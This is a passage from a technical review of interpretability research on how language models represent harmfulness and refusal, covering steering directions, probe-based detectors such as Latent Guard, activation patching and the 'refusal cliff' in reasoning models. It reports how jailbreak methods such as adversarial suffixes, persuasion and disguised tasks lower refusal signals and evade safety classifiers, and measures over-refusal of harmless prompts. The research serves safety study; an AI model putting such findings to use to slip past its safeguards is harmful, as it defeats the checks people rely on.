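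The average over layers can show which token carries a signal but not which layers carry it, because a large difference in a few layers and a small one in every layer can produce the same value. In Llama 2, the average at the last prompt token combines later layers, which carry a strong refusal signal, with early layers, which do not. Mishra and colleagues computed the score one layer at a time and found that, in roughly the first 40% of layers, the last prompt token was no more closely tied to the model's own refusals than the last instruction token was.

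### Comparing models that disagree

A harmfulness score can correlate with a model's refusals without containing anything specific to that model. Blatantly harmful requests tend both to score high and to draw refusals from every model. Mishra and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models with each other. They gave 1,048 prompts to 15 open chat models of up to 32 billion parameters and, for each pair of models $A$ and $B$, kept the prompts that exactly one of the two refused. If $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which $A$'s score predicts $A$'s refusals on those prompts, the test statistic is

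$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose each prompt had the same score in both models, and these scores ordered 70% of the pairs of prompts correctly for $A$. They would order only 30% correctly for $B$, because $B$ answered every prompt that $A$ refused. The two values would sum to 1, and $\Pi$ would be zero. A positive $\Pi$ means the scores follow each model's own refusals.

Using the averaged cluster score, Mishra and colleagues found a median $\Pi$ of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. The model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal word gave 0.45. The contrast between the two tokens therefore extends well beyond the three original models, but in 6 of the 15 models, the score at the last instruction token still distinguished the harmless prompts that the model refused from those it answered, even among prompts that other models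 refused equally often.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) narrows down where in the template the refusal signal appears. It compares 1-billion-parameter models with the same pretraining data and safety training but different pretraining random seeds. When two such models differed in how often they refused a jailbreak prompt, the one with the larger projection on its own refusal direction tended to refuse more often. The correlation was 0.58 at the last prompt token in layer 13, but stayed below 0.3 at every template token before the last two, in every layer tested.

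Two other papers report results consistent with this. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examines the template token just before the reply in four newer models. Activations there vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the same layers, which suggests that this position retains much less detail about the request. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studies conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns. It finds only weak cosine similarity between harmfulness directions taken from instruction tokens and directions taken from later tokens that separate successful attacks from failed ones.

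### The word or punctuation mark at the end

The activation at the last instruction token depends partly on which token it is, which can distort measurements of harmfulness taken there. Chang and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at this token for 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the token's identity explained 97–99% of the variance in projections onto the direction. The direction probably reflected mainly the difference between words and punctuation, because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute it ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer found the same confound in reverse, with the harmful prompts ending in punctuation.

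A similar effect could contribute to the clusters found by Zhao and colleagues, who also took prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca. If the harmless requests more often ended in punctuation, for example, a refused XSTest question could fall into the harmless cluster because of its question mark. Their comparison would be more convincing with matched endings. The last prompt token is less affected because it is the same in every prompt, but in the models Chang and colleagues studied, the final token of the request still explained 19–57% of the variance in refusal projections at that position.

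### The reply-inversion test

Steering gives better evidence that the harmfulness direction represents more than incidental differences in wording. Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction as the difference between the refused and answered centres at the last prompt token. They then added each direction to the activations of harmless instructions, one layer at a time.

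In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at layer nine made the model refuse 94% of the harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction at layer eleven made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The researchers suggest that a harmfulness signal may not always be enough to trigger a refusal. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. By comparison, the activations of held-out refused instructions averaged a cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered instructions averaged −0.14.

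A low cosine similarity doesn't show that the directions have different effects, and neither does the refusal rate, because both directions raise it. The researchers therefore designed a task in which a harmful request calls for an affirmative reply. They put the request into a sentence about what the user wants and added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

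For a harmless request, the correct reply is "No", which is also a typical way to refuse. If a direction makes the request seem more harmful to the model, adding it should change the answer to "Certainly". If the direction only promotes refusal words, the answer should remain "No". In Qwen2, the two directions had these different effects:

| Request | Reply without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
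|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it shifts replies to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it shifts replies to "No" | Subtracting it mostly leaves "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction led to refusals of ordinary requests and to affirmative answers in the inverted task, which a direction that only promoted negative words could not do. The refusal direction pushed towards refusal words in both tasks, and subtracting it on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if it mainly affected the form of the reply. The other two models gave similar results.

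The comparison is flawed because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. Strongly steering the model towards "No" at the end of the prompt could hide a change in how it represented the request. However, the refusal direction had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they added it only to the request, which makes such masking less likely.

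The researchers also varied the question's wording by model, because smaller models sometimes ignored the question and carried out the original request. As with the steering by Zou and colleagues, the result doesn't show that the unmodified model relies on the same signal.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into Latent Guard, the detector that Llorente-Saguer later tested. It computes the two centres from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and flags a prompt if $\Delta_{\text{harmful}}$ is zero or positive.

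They compared Latent Guard with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on prompts that the chat model itself had handled wrongly. Three groups were successful jailbreaks: harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, requests reworded with persuasive arguments, and requests inserted into ready-made jailbreak text. The other two groups were harmless requests that the model had refused and harmful requests that it had answered. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of Latent Guard, then of Llama Guard 3.

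| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Ready-made jailbreak text | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The first three rows also show how often the harmfulness score stayed positive when a jailbreak succeeded. Adversarial suffixes usually lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while persuasion more often lowered both.

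Each row contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged anything resembling a jailbreak would do well on the first three rows. Mishra and colleagues tested for this using harmful and harmless requests wrapped in the same kinds of jailbreak. With Llama-3-8B, Latent Guard missed 58% of the harmful prompts and flagged 36% of the harmless ones. These error rates sum to 0.94, where random guessing would give 1. Across the 15 models, the sum ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, compared with 0.50 for Llama Guard 3.

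On a larger set of 2,248 reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62, and Llama Guard 3 beat it in every model, with an AUROC of 0.81. Llama Guard 3 did poorly on persuasion in the table because persuasive wording lowered its scores below the fixed threshold for harmful requests, even though the wording barely changed how it ranked them. The original comparison therefore reflects where Llama Guard 3's threshold lies as well as how well it recognises harm.

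Zhao and colleagues reported weaknesses in their own detector, Latent Guard, on two datasets of real user messages and online text. On ToxicChat, Latent Guard caught 34% of the unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3. With Llama 2, Latent Guard caught 73%, but it also flagged about 65% of the safe messages. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, it caught 20–53% of each unsafe category with Qwen2 and Llama 3. Adding a small number of examples from the category, such as 50, raised this to 83–96%.

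They attribute the failures to unfamiliar data. One reason may be that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. Centres computed from one mixture of requests may therefore be a poor reference for another.

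Latent Guard was more stable under fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer held-out harmful requests, but the requests' harmfulness scores hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still flag them. This agrees with Llorente-Saguer's finding that harmfulness remains readable after refusal is removed.

A direction at the last prompt token also remained stable through fine-tuning. The researchers took the average activation at that token for harmful requests the fine-tuned model answered and subtracted the average for harmless requests it answered. Steering harmless requests along the resulting direction still produced many refusals. If the last prompt token encoded only whether the model was about to refuse, the two groups should not differ along a direction that causes refusals, since the model answered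 both. The fine-tuning may have left most of the earlier computation intact and mainly changed how the model turned it into a reply.

### Whether the score measures a belief

Zhao and colleagues define a model's belief about a prompt by the cluster its activation falls into, so under their definition the model has a belief about every prompt. In the ordinary sense, believing a request is harmful implies that the model represents it as harmful and that this representation affects what the model does next. The reply-inversion test best supports the ordinary sense, because changing the activations changed the model's answer to a direct question about harm. But that evidence concerns the harmfulness direction at particular layers, so it doesn't validate using an average over all layers to measure whether the model believes a particular request is harmful.

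The score also reacts to wording that should not affect a belief about the request. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a user wants synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered normally, but its score at the last instruction token flagged the prompt. Gemma-3-12B refused, and only its score at the last prompt token flagged the prompt. On their reworded prompts, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs ranked harmfulness better than the published Latent Guard in all 15 models. The classifier had more training data, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples per class raised its median AUROC only to 0.65, compared with 0.75 for the classifier.

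The activations contain more information about harmfulness than Latent Guard extracts. A linear probe at the last instruction token, trained on the same 2,000 examples per class, reached a median AUROC of 0.81. It had no clear overall advantage over classifiers that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of the text, but on persuasive rewordings it beat the corresponding linear classifier by 0.11 AUROC, with a clear gain in every model. A poor Latent Guard score is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the harm. A good score is also weak evidence that the model understood it, so "harmfulness score" is the safer name for the measure.

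## Which layers and components carry harmfulness and refusal

Researchers use three main methods to find where a signal appears in the sequence of attention and MLP updates. They can train a probe on the residual stream at every layer, apply the logit lens at every layer, or compare the residual stream just before and after each attention or MLP update and attribute the change to that component.

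These methods often give different depths, even in the same model. A probe can use information in any form that a classifier can learn, whereas the logit lens picks up only what the model's output layer could already turn into words.

### Probes at every layer

Even with a single method, "the layer of recognition" depends on the rule for choosing it. Suppose a probe on the starting vectors of a six-layer model has an AUROC of 0.50, and probes after layers 1 to 6 have AUROCs of 0.60, 0.65, 0.85, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91. The first layer above chance is layer 1, the largest increase comes at layer 3, and the highest AUROC is at layer 5. The first layer above chance also depends on the amount of test data. It would be layer 1 with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, but layer 2 with 30 of each, because an AUROC of 0.60 on so few prompts could easily be luck.

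In an appendix, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports linear classifiers trained to tell apart ten categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at the last prompt token. All the prompts were harmful, so the classifiers were not tested on separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The mean AUROC was 0.903 at layer 0, the first of 28 layers, and 0.937 at layer 22, which had done best on validation data. A rule that picks the earliest layer with a high AUROC would therefore select layer 0, while a rule that picks the best layer on validation data would select layer 22, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.034.

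In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural probe on the last token's activations at every layer of seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, the probe did poorly on the starting vectors, improved sharply at layer 1 and approached a perfect AUROC in deeper layers. They conclude that safety-relevant signals emerge early and that later layers refine them.

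The jump at layer 1 may only show that information about the prompt's words has reached the last token, which can't carry any information about the rest of the prompt until attention has run once. A probe could separate the two classes in the training data by vocabulary alone. The harmful class consisted of 1,000 sexual or otherwise explicit image descriptions, and the harmless class of 1,000 descriptions of home scenes, which another model wrote to a similar structure.

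Some layers that detected harmful plain prompts failed on reworded ones. Liu and colleagues tested prefixes and suffixes, such as a claim that the text is fictional, as well as role-play and other rewordings. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the early layers still detected most harmful prompts with a prefix, but the deeper layers missed many of them. Suffixes mainly disrupted detection in the intermediate layers. No type of rewording was consistently detectable at every layer, so a layer chosen for its AUROC on plain prompts may work poorly when an attacker rewords the prompt.

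Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each harmful prompt's activations and those of its reworded version. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewordings that changed the meaning or framing had a similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the early layers. The similarity stayed fairly steady through the middle layers, then fell below 0.6 after layer 25. They interpret the late fall as the point where the model overrides its refusal. But cosine similarity responds to any difference between two activations, and the last layers prepare the next token. If the two prompts lead to replies with different opening words, their activations should diverge in those layers even if earlier computation had already determined whether the model would refuse.

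### When "sorry" ranks first

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* also applies the logit lens at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers tracked the rank of "sorry" at the position that predicts it, using 17 harmful prompts for which the reply began "I'm sorry, but I". At layer 18, "sorry" did not rank first for any prompt. It ranked first for 14 prompts at layer 22, and had done so for all 17 by layer 23.

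The paper warns that these readings do not identify layer 22 or 23 as the causal point at which the model decides to refuse. "Sorry" is the third token of the reply, so the lens shows how the model continues after it has already written "I'm". The same researchers could predict whether the model would refuse from layer 22 at the last prompt token, before it had written anything, with a validation AUROC of 0.993.

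Ranking first is also a threshold, so a word could climb from ten-thousandth place to second over ten layers, then cross it in the next through a tiny change in score. The layer where the word takes first place would then be poor evidence of which layers contributed most to its rise.

Later in the same replies, after "I'm sorry, but I", the model continues with "cannot", "can't" or "don't". In nine of the ten examples the paper plots, that word, or its first part, first reached the top rank between layers 19 and 27. The reply already contains an apology at this point, so the variation between examples may mainly reflect the layer at which the wording is settled.

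### Measuring each update

Weng and colleagues measured what attention and MLP updates contribute in 18 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each paired with a harmless request of similar sentence structure. They used 70 of these prompt pairs to train the probes and 30 to test them. They took measurements just before the first word of the visible answer in the tuned models, and at the final input token in the base models.

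For harmfulness, they trained a probe on each update itself, $a_\ell$ or $m_\ell$. They also measured how much adding the update improved a probe on the residual stream:

$$\delta_\ell^A = \text{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell], \qquad \delta_\ell^M = \text{AUC}[x_{\ell+1}] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}].$$

An update can carry plenty of information about harmfulness and still have a gain near zero, if the residual stream already contained that information.

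Averaged over layers, attention updates had a higher AUROC than MLP updates in all 36 models. The gap was largest in early layers. Adding the attention updates to the residual stream also improved separation there, mostly in early layers, while adding the MLP updates left it unchanged or slightly worse.

This result partly follows from where the measurement was made. In a chat model, the last prompt token starts from the same vector for every request, so attention has to bring in information about the request before any MLP there can use it. The experiment also shows that MLPs do little to make harmfulness easier to read afterwards. MLPs might play a larger part at the words of the request, where the starting vectors differ.

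For refusal, they used RES, the score that weighs refusal words against compliant ones. The refusal writing score is the change in RES across an update:

$$\text{RWS}_\ell^A = \text{RES}(x_\ell^{\text{attn}}) - \text{RES}(x_\ell), \qquad \text{RWS}_\ell^M = \text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x_\ell^{\text{attn}}).$$

A component that raised RES equally for every prompt would not be responding to harm. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. For component $U$, either attention or the MLP, the harm-selective gap is

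$$\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^U = \overline{\text{RWS}}_{\ell,\text{harmful}}^U - \overline{\text{RWS}}_{\ell,\text{harmless}}^U.$$

Suppose an MLP moves RES from −2 to 1 on a harmful prompt and from −4 to −3 on a harmless one. Its writing scores are 3 and 1, so the harm-selective gap is 2. The MLP also raises RES on the harmless prompt, but at −3 the compliant words still have about 20 times the weight of the refusal words.

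In a chat model, the sum of these gaps over all layers and both components equals the final difference in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts, because each update starts where the previous one ended and the starting vectors are identical. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention contributed −0.05 in total and the MLPs contributed 12.32. The MLP total exceeded the attention total in all 18 tuned models.

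The result depends on a list of words, and one of the eight refusal words is "I", which can also open a helpful answer. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement in three models with three other vocabularies, two of which came from the models' own replies. The MLPs contributed more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and vocabulary. The exception was Qwen3-8B with a longer list, where the totals were 7.16 for the MLPs and 7.73 for attention. But all the alternative lists also include "I", so this check does not show what would happen without it.

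A more basic limitation comes from the logit lens. If an early layer represents the coming refusal in a form that the output layer can't decode, and a late MLP converts it into scores for "I" and "sorry", the logit lens attributes the refusal entirely to the late MLP. A high writing score therefore identifies where refusal evidence becomes decodable as words, which may be well after the model has computed the information that determines the refusal.

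### What post-training changes

In the pairs of models, post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, did not make harmfulness systematically easier to read from the attention or MLP updates. This agrees with Llorente-Saguer's result for small base models. After post-training, the MLPs wrote more of the refusal signal in all 18 pairs, and attention wrote more of it in 12.

The MLPs also cancelled each other's contributions less after post-training. For every unit of harm-selective refusal evidence that some MLPs added, others removed 0.78 units before post-training and 0.32 after. For attention, this ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so attention still removed more than it added.

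To check whether MLPs wrote refusal words more strongly simply because they had larger effects on all words, Weng and colleagues compared the refusal vocabulary with 16 random vocabularies of the same size. The MLPs' positive contributions to the refusal vocabulary were 1.10 times those to a typical random vocabulary before post-training and 4.20 times afterwards. For attention, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.63.

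Refusal writing also appeared to move towards the end of the model. The median share of positive MLP writing in the final quarter of the layers rose from 23.01% in the base models, close to the 25% an even spread would give, to 63.86% in the tuned models. But only the tuned models received a chat template, so the inputs differed as well as the models.

In a further test, Weng and colleagues gave both members of six pairs the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured at the final colon.

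| Model pair | MLP writing, base → tuned | Share in final quarter, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

MLP writing became stronger in all six pairs, although only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B. The share in the final quarter of layers rose in only two pairs. The increase in strength is therefore a fairly solid effect of post-training, while the shift towards late layers depends on the model and may be largely due to the chat template.

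### Swapping attention and restoring the MLPs

Weng and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the harmfulness signal in attention leads to the refusal signal in MLPs, since reading the two signals separately cannot show this. They first replaced single updates at the position just before the answer. Putting an attention update from a harmful prompt into the run for its paired harmless prompt generally raised the final refusal evidence. The MLP in the same layer responded much less, so if attention affects the refusal signal that MLPs write, it probably does so through MLPs in several later layers.

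The main experiment combined two interventions. They replaced the attention updates in a few layers where harmfulness was most readable, and let the rest of the run respond. They then repeated this while forcing a set of later MLPs to produce the updates from the original, unpatched run. If $S$ is the final refusal evidence, the share of the effect that this restoration removes is

$$\frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{restored}}}{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

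For example, if patching raises a harmless prompt's score from −6 to −1 and restoration lowers it to −4, restoration has removed 3 of the 5 units of increase, or 60%.

With 100 prompt pairs, putting harmful updates into harmless prompts produced 64% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B. It produced only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B, so the route through these MLPs accounts for little of the effect in that model.

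Because restoring any large part of the later computation might undo some of the change, Weng and colleagues restored either the MLP or the attention updates in the same later layers, using prompts they had not used to choose those layers. These figures combine both directions of patching.

| Model | Effect removed by restoring MLPs | Effect removed by restoring attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
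| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative share means restoration made the effect larger. The MLPs mattered more in all three models. However, the selection rule evidently isn't stable in Llama. Choosing the layers from half as many prompt pairs moved the selected MLPs from layers 14–18 to layers 22–23, and the new layers removed much less of the effect.

The exact layers mattered much less in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B. For harmful updates in harmless prompts, restoring a random set of later MLPs in Gemma removed 74% of the effect, while restoring the selected set removed 82%. In Qwen3-8B, the random set removed 30% and the selected set removed 65%. Each model had just one random set, so these comparisons are rough.

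The patches also changed how often the models refused harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B refused 11 of 100 in normal use, 39 with patched attention and 14 after restoration. For Gemma-4-12B, the counts were 14, 58 and 16. When the models had first written out their reasoning, patching raised refusals only from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma-4-12B, probably because the patch altered only the position just before the answer and left the earlier reasoning available to attention.

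### Measurements during reasoning

Weng and colleagues tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals through the reasoning of six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. They measured both at six points: the start of the assistant's turn, the start of the reasoning, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and just before the answer. Harmfulness remained readable at all six, though less clearly in the middle than at either end. The MLPs' contribution to refusal stayed low throughout the reasoning, then rose to a median of 16.76 just before the answer. With reasoning switched off, the median contribution at the corresponding position was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention.

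A model may already have settled on a refusal even when refusal writing is low during reasoning, because the score compares words that tend to open replies. For example, a model that has just written "this is illegal, so I should decline" has arguably decided to refuse, but the score could be near zero because neither an apology nor "Sure" is a likely next word. With the other vocabularies, the rise also comes just before the answer in the two models tested, but they have the same limitation because they too consist of words from visible replies.

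### Two detectors called Sentinel

Liu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues each built a detector called Sentinel, but the two work quite differently. Liu and colleagues feed residual-stream activations from several layers into a classifier that labels the prompt harmful or safe. They choose layers whose probes respond differently to rewordings, so that the classifier can use one layer to detect harmful prompts it would miss using another. With Qwen2.5-7B, the detector averaged 90.5% accuracy on four test sets, compared with 64.7% when they asked the model to judge the prompts. On the set that included tweets, the detector's AUROC was 0.751, lower than the 0.855 for the model's own judgement.

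Weng and colleagues measure harmfulness and refusal separately. Their perception score, $P$, averages standardised harmfulness-probe scores over selected attention layers. Their decision score, $D$, averages refusal writing over selected MLP layers. Both scores were high for plain harmful requests and low for ordinary harmless ones.

In three models, perception and refusal writing varied by type of jailbreak. ReNeLLM, which disguises requests as tasks such as code completion, had the lowest perception scores and succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN, two automated methods for finding jailbreak prompts, had higher perception scores, but refusal writing was still weak and the attacks often worked. Optimised suffixes barely reduced refusal writing and succeeded less often. Harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused scored higher on both measures than those they answered, although their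 perception scores were below those of plain harmful requests.

Low perception scores under ReNeLLM might mean that the model represents the request as less harmful, or that the probes, which Weng and colleagues trained on short, plain requests, work poorly on disguised ones. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Latent Guard had the same difficulty with reworded prompts.

Weng and colleagues then used the measurements to decide whether to add a reminder to the prompt before the model answered. A classifier used the layers' individual values to predict whether the model was about to make a mistake, and the system could add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both, or add no reminder. They tested this mostly on requests that each of eight models had previously handled wrongly, which explains the very high error rates without a reminder.

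| Method | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of previously over-refused requests | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 30.5% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| Chosen from perception features | 39.9% | 74.3% | 38.1% |
| Chosen from decision features | 37.2% | 67.5% | 35.0% |
| Chosen from both | 35.2% | 55.7% | 30.3% |

The mean error also includes the refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests, which was below 3% for every method shown. Using both signals helped, but most of the benefit disappeared when Weng and colleagues reduced them to one average perception score and one average decision score. The mean error was then 39.3%, compared with 41.4% for the average decision score alone. The individual layers' values therefore contain much information that the two averages lose.

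### A multilingual mixture-of-experts model

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. In 18 of its 19 layers, a router sends each token to six of 128 small networks, called experts, instead of to a single MLP. Multilingual models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in other languages, and the researchers wanted to know whether Sarvam-30B fails to detect the harm in those languages.

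Detection did not seem to be the problem, because harmfulness was represented in much the same way across languages at layer 11. The English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions for five Indian languages, which had a similarity of 0.95 with each other. Layer 11 was also where the language was hardest to identify, with a classifier's accuracy falling from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40%.

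The researchers then compared refused and answered prompts along the harmfulness direction. The two groups were furthest apart at layer 9, by 0.95 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75 if both follow bell curves of equal width. This result measures only how well the harmfulness signal distinguishes refused from answered prompts, and harmful and harmless prompts may be easiest to separate at a different layer.

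The overall difference between refused and answered replies was much larger in late layers, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. The last figure is inflated because activations at layer 18 are unusually long in general. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Some of that angle may reflect a change of position, as with the two pooling methods in Llorente-Saguer's study, because the researchers took one direction from the input and the other from the point where the model gives its verdict.

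The paper tested whether the harmfulness signal leads directly to refusal words. It added the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of refusal words across layers. The paper says the increase fades within about two layers, but its figures show a slower decline. The increase was 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. By layer 18, the log-probability was 1.31 lower than without steering.

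Even a lasting increase of that size would have made no difference. Without steering, the log-probability of refusal words at layer 18 was about −38, or a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Refusal words were never plausible next tokens at that position, so this test gives little evidence about whether the harmfulness signal contributes to a refusal later in the reply.

Adding the direction again at every generated token did produce refusals. At layer 10, this turned 65% of answered harmful prompts into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. With the direction added, the model refused only 4% of harmless prompts. In a separate comparison of layers, the success rate was 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The researchers infer that the model commits to refusing or answering around layers 11 and 12. Alternatively, adding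 the direction later may succeed less often because fewer layers remain in which it can affect the reply.

Two attribution methods identified the components that affected the refusal score most. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component's output raises or lowers the score. The other method uses gradients to estimate each component's effect on the score, including its effect through later layers. In both, the experts at layer 18 raise the score and attention in the same layer lowers it. The gradient method estimated these effects at +9.5 and −8.9. Similarly, Weng and colleagues found that MLPs add refusal evidence and attention removes more than it adds.

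Halving the output of attention at layer 18 made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered. It increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by only 9%. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and degraded the replies, so weakening attention, which opposed refusal, was the less damaging way to increase refusals. The gradient method showed a similar pair of effects in another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at layers 47 and 40. Direct logit attribution showed almost no effect from attention there, so the choice of method can determine whether a component appears to matter.

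The paper also suggests why detection could be shared across languages while refusal varies. At layer 11, 43% of the experts most associated with harmful prompts in either English or the Indian languages were common to both. At layer 18, the share was 3%, about what chance would give. This is a correlation, and the researchers present it only as a possible explanation.

### One model in three studies

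Three of these papers include Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their layer maps can be compared on the same model. Layer numbers appear to start at 1 in Liu and colleagues' paper, and they start at 0 in the other two.

| Measurement | Source | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations used to detect harmful prompts | Liu and colleagues | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 |
| Harmfulness most readable from attention updates | Weng and colleagues | 18–19 |
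| Sustained refusal writing by MLPs | Weng and colleagues | 14–25 |
| Largest MLP refusal writing, plain-text input | Weng and colleagues | 23 |
| Layer chosen to predict the coming refusal | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 22 |
| "Sorry" first ranks first | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 22–23 |

The measurements of refusal agree fairly well on layers 22 and 23, even though they come from different tokens and prompts. The measurements of harmfulness agree much less, because one selection favoured layers that miss different cases and the other favoured layers with the highest AUROC.

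Sustained refusal writing begins at layer 14, four layers before harmfulness is most readable from attention, so this model starts preparing a refusal before it has finished recognising harm. The earlier MLPs presumably respond to information about the request that attention had already delivered by layer 14.

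## How the signals change while the model reasons and answers

A model writes its reply one token at a time, running another forward pass for each token. Each pass adds a column to the grid of activations and leaves the earlier columns unchanged, so a harmfulness or refusal reading becomes a time series once the model starts to write. If the model represents a request as harmful only after writing 50 words, the reading stays low at the end of the request and rises only at later tokens.

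Suppose a probe gives 0.2 at the last prompt token, 0.8 partway through the reply, 0.3 a little later and 0.7 at the end. Recognition came late, faded and returned. The peak is 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the final value is 0.7, so any single number leaves out most of the pattern. Two runs on the same prompt have identical readings up to the last prompt token, but models usually draw each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so the readings diverge once the words differ.

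The series is longest in reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace (chain of thought) before the visible answer. Hundreds of words may separate the request from the point where the model refuses or complies. In the Qwen models that Weng and colleagues tested, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the trace, but the MLPs added little refusal evidence until just before the answer.

### The refusal cliff

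In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the output of a refusal probe through the traces of open reasoning models. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, on each model's last-layer activation at the final token of the full sequence of request, trace and the short template that closes the trace. The positive examples were AdvBench requests that the model had refused, identified by searching the first 32 tokens of the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The negative examples were harmless requests that the model had complied with. The probe reached over 95% accuracy on held-out examples.

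Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace, rescaling positions to 0–100 because traces differ in length. In models that often answered harmful requests, the score rose gradually, levelled off, and fell abruptly over the last few tokens, where the closing template is. The plateau was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family, but in those models the score fell little or not at all, and in some it rose at the end. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less aligned models recognise the harm and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses the intention just before the answer.

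The probe can't show that the model has an "intention" to refuse. All its positive training examples were harmful and refused, and all the negative ones were harmless and answered, so it may have learned harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness at the end of the user's text and refusal in the template tokens after it. If reasoning models do something similar at the end of the trace, a probe that had learned a mixture would detect harmfulness on the plateau and the coming answer at the template. Its score would then fall in any model that was about to comply, whether or not the model had ever been about to refuse.

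The position where the probe was trained also matters. The probe learned to distinguish refusal from compliance at the final token before the answer, so a successful probe should score low there when the model goes on to comply. The surprising plateau comes from ordinary reasoning tokens, on which the probe was not trained. At those tokens, the last layer mostly serves to predict the next word of the trace, so a passage about laws or dangers could raise the score without making a refusal more likely.

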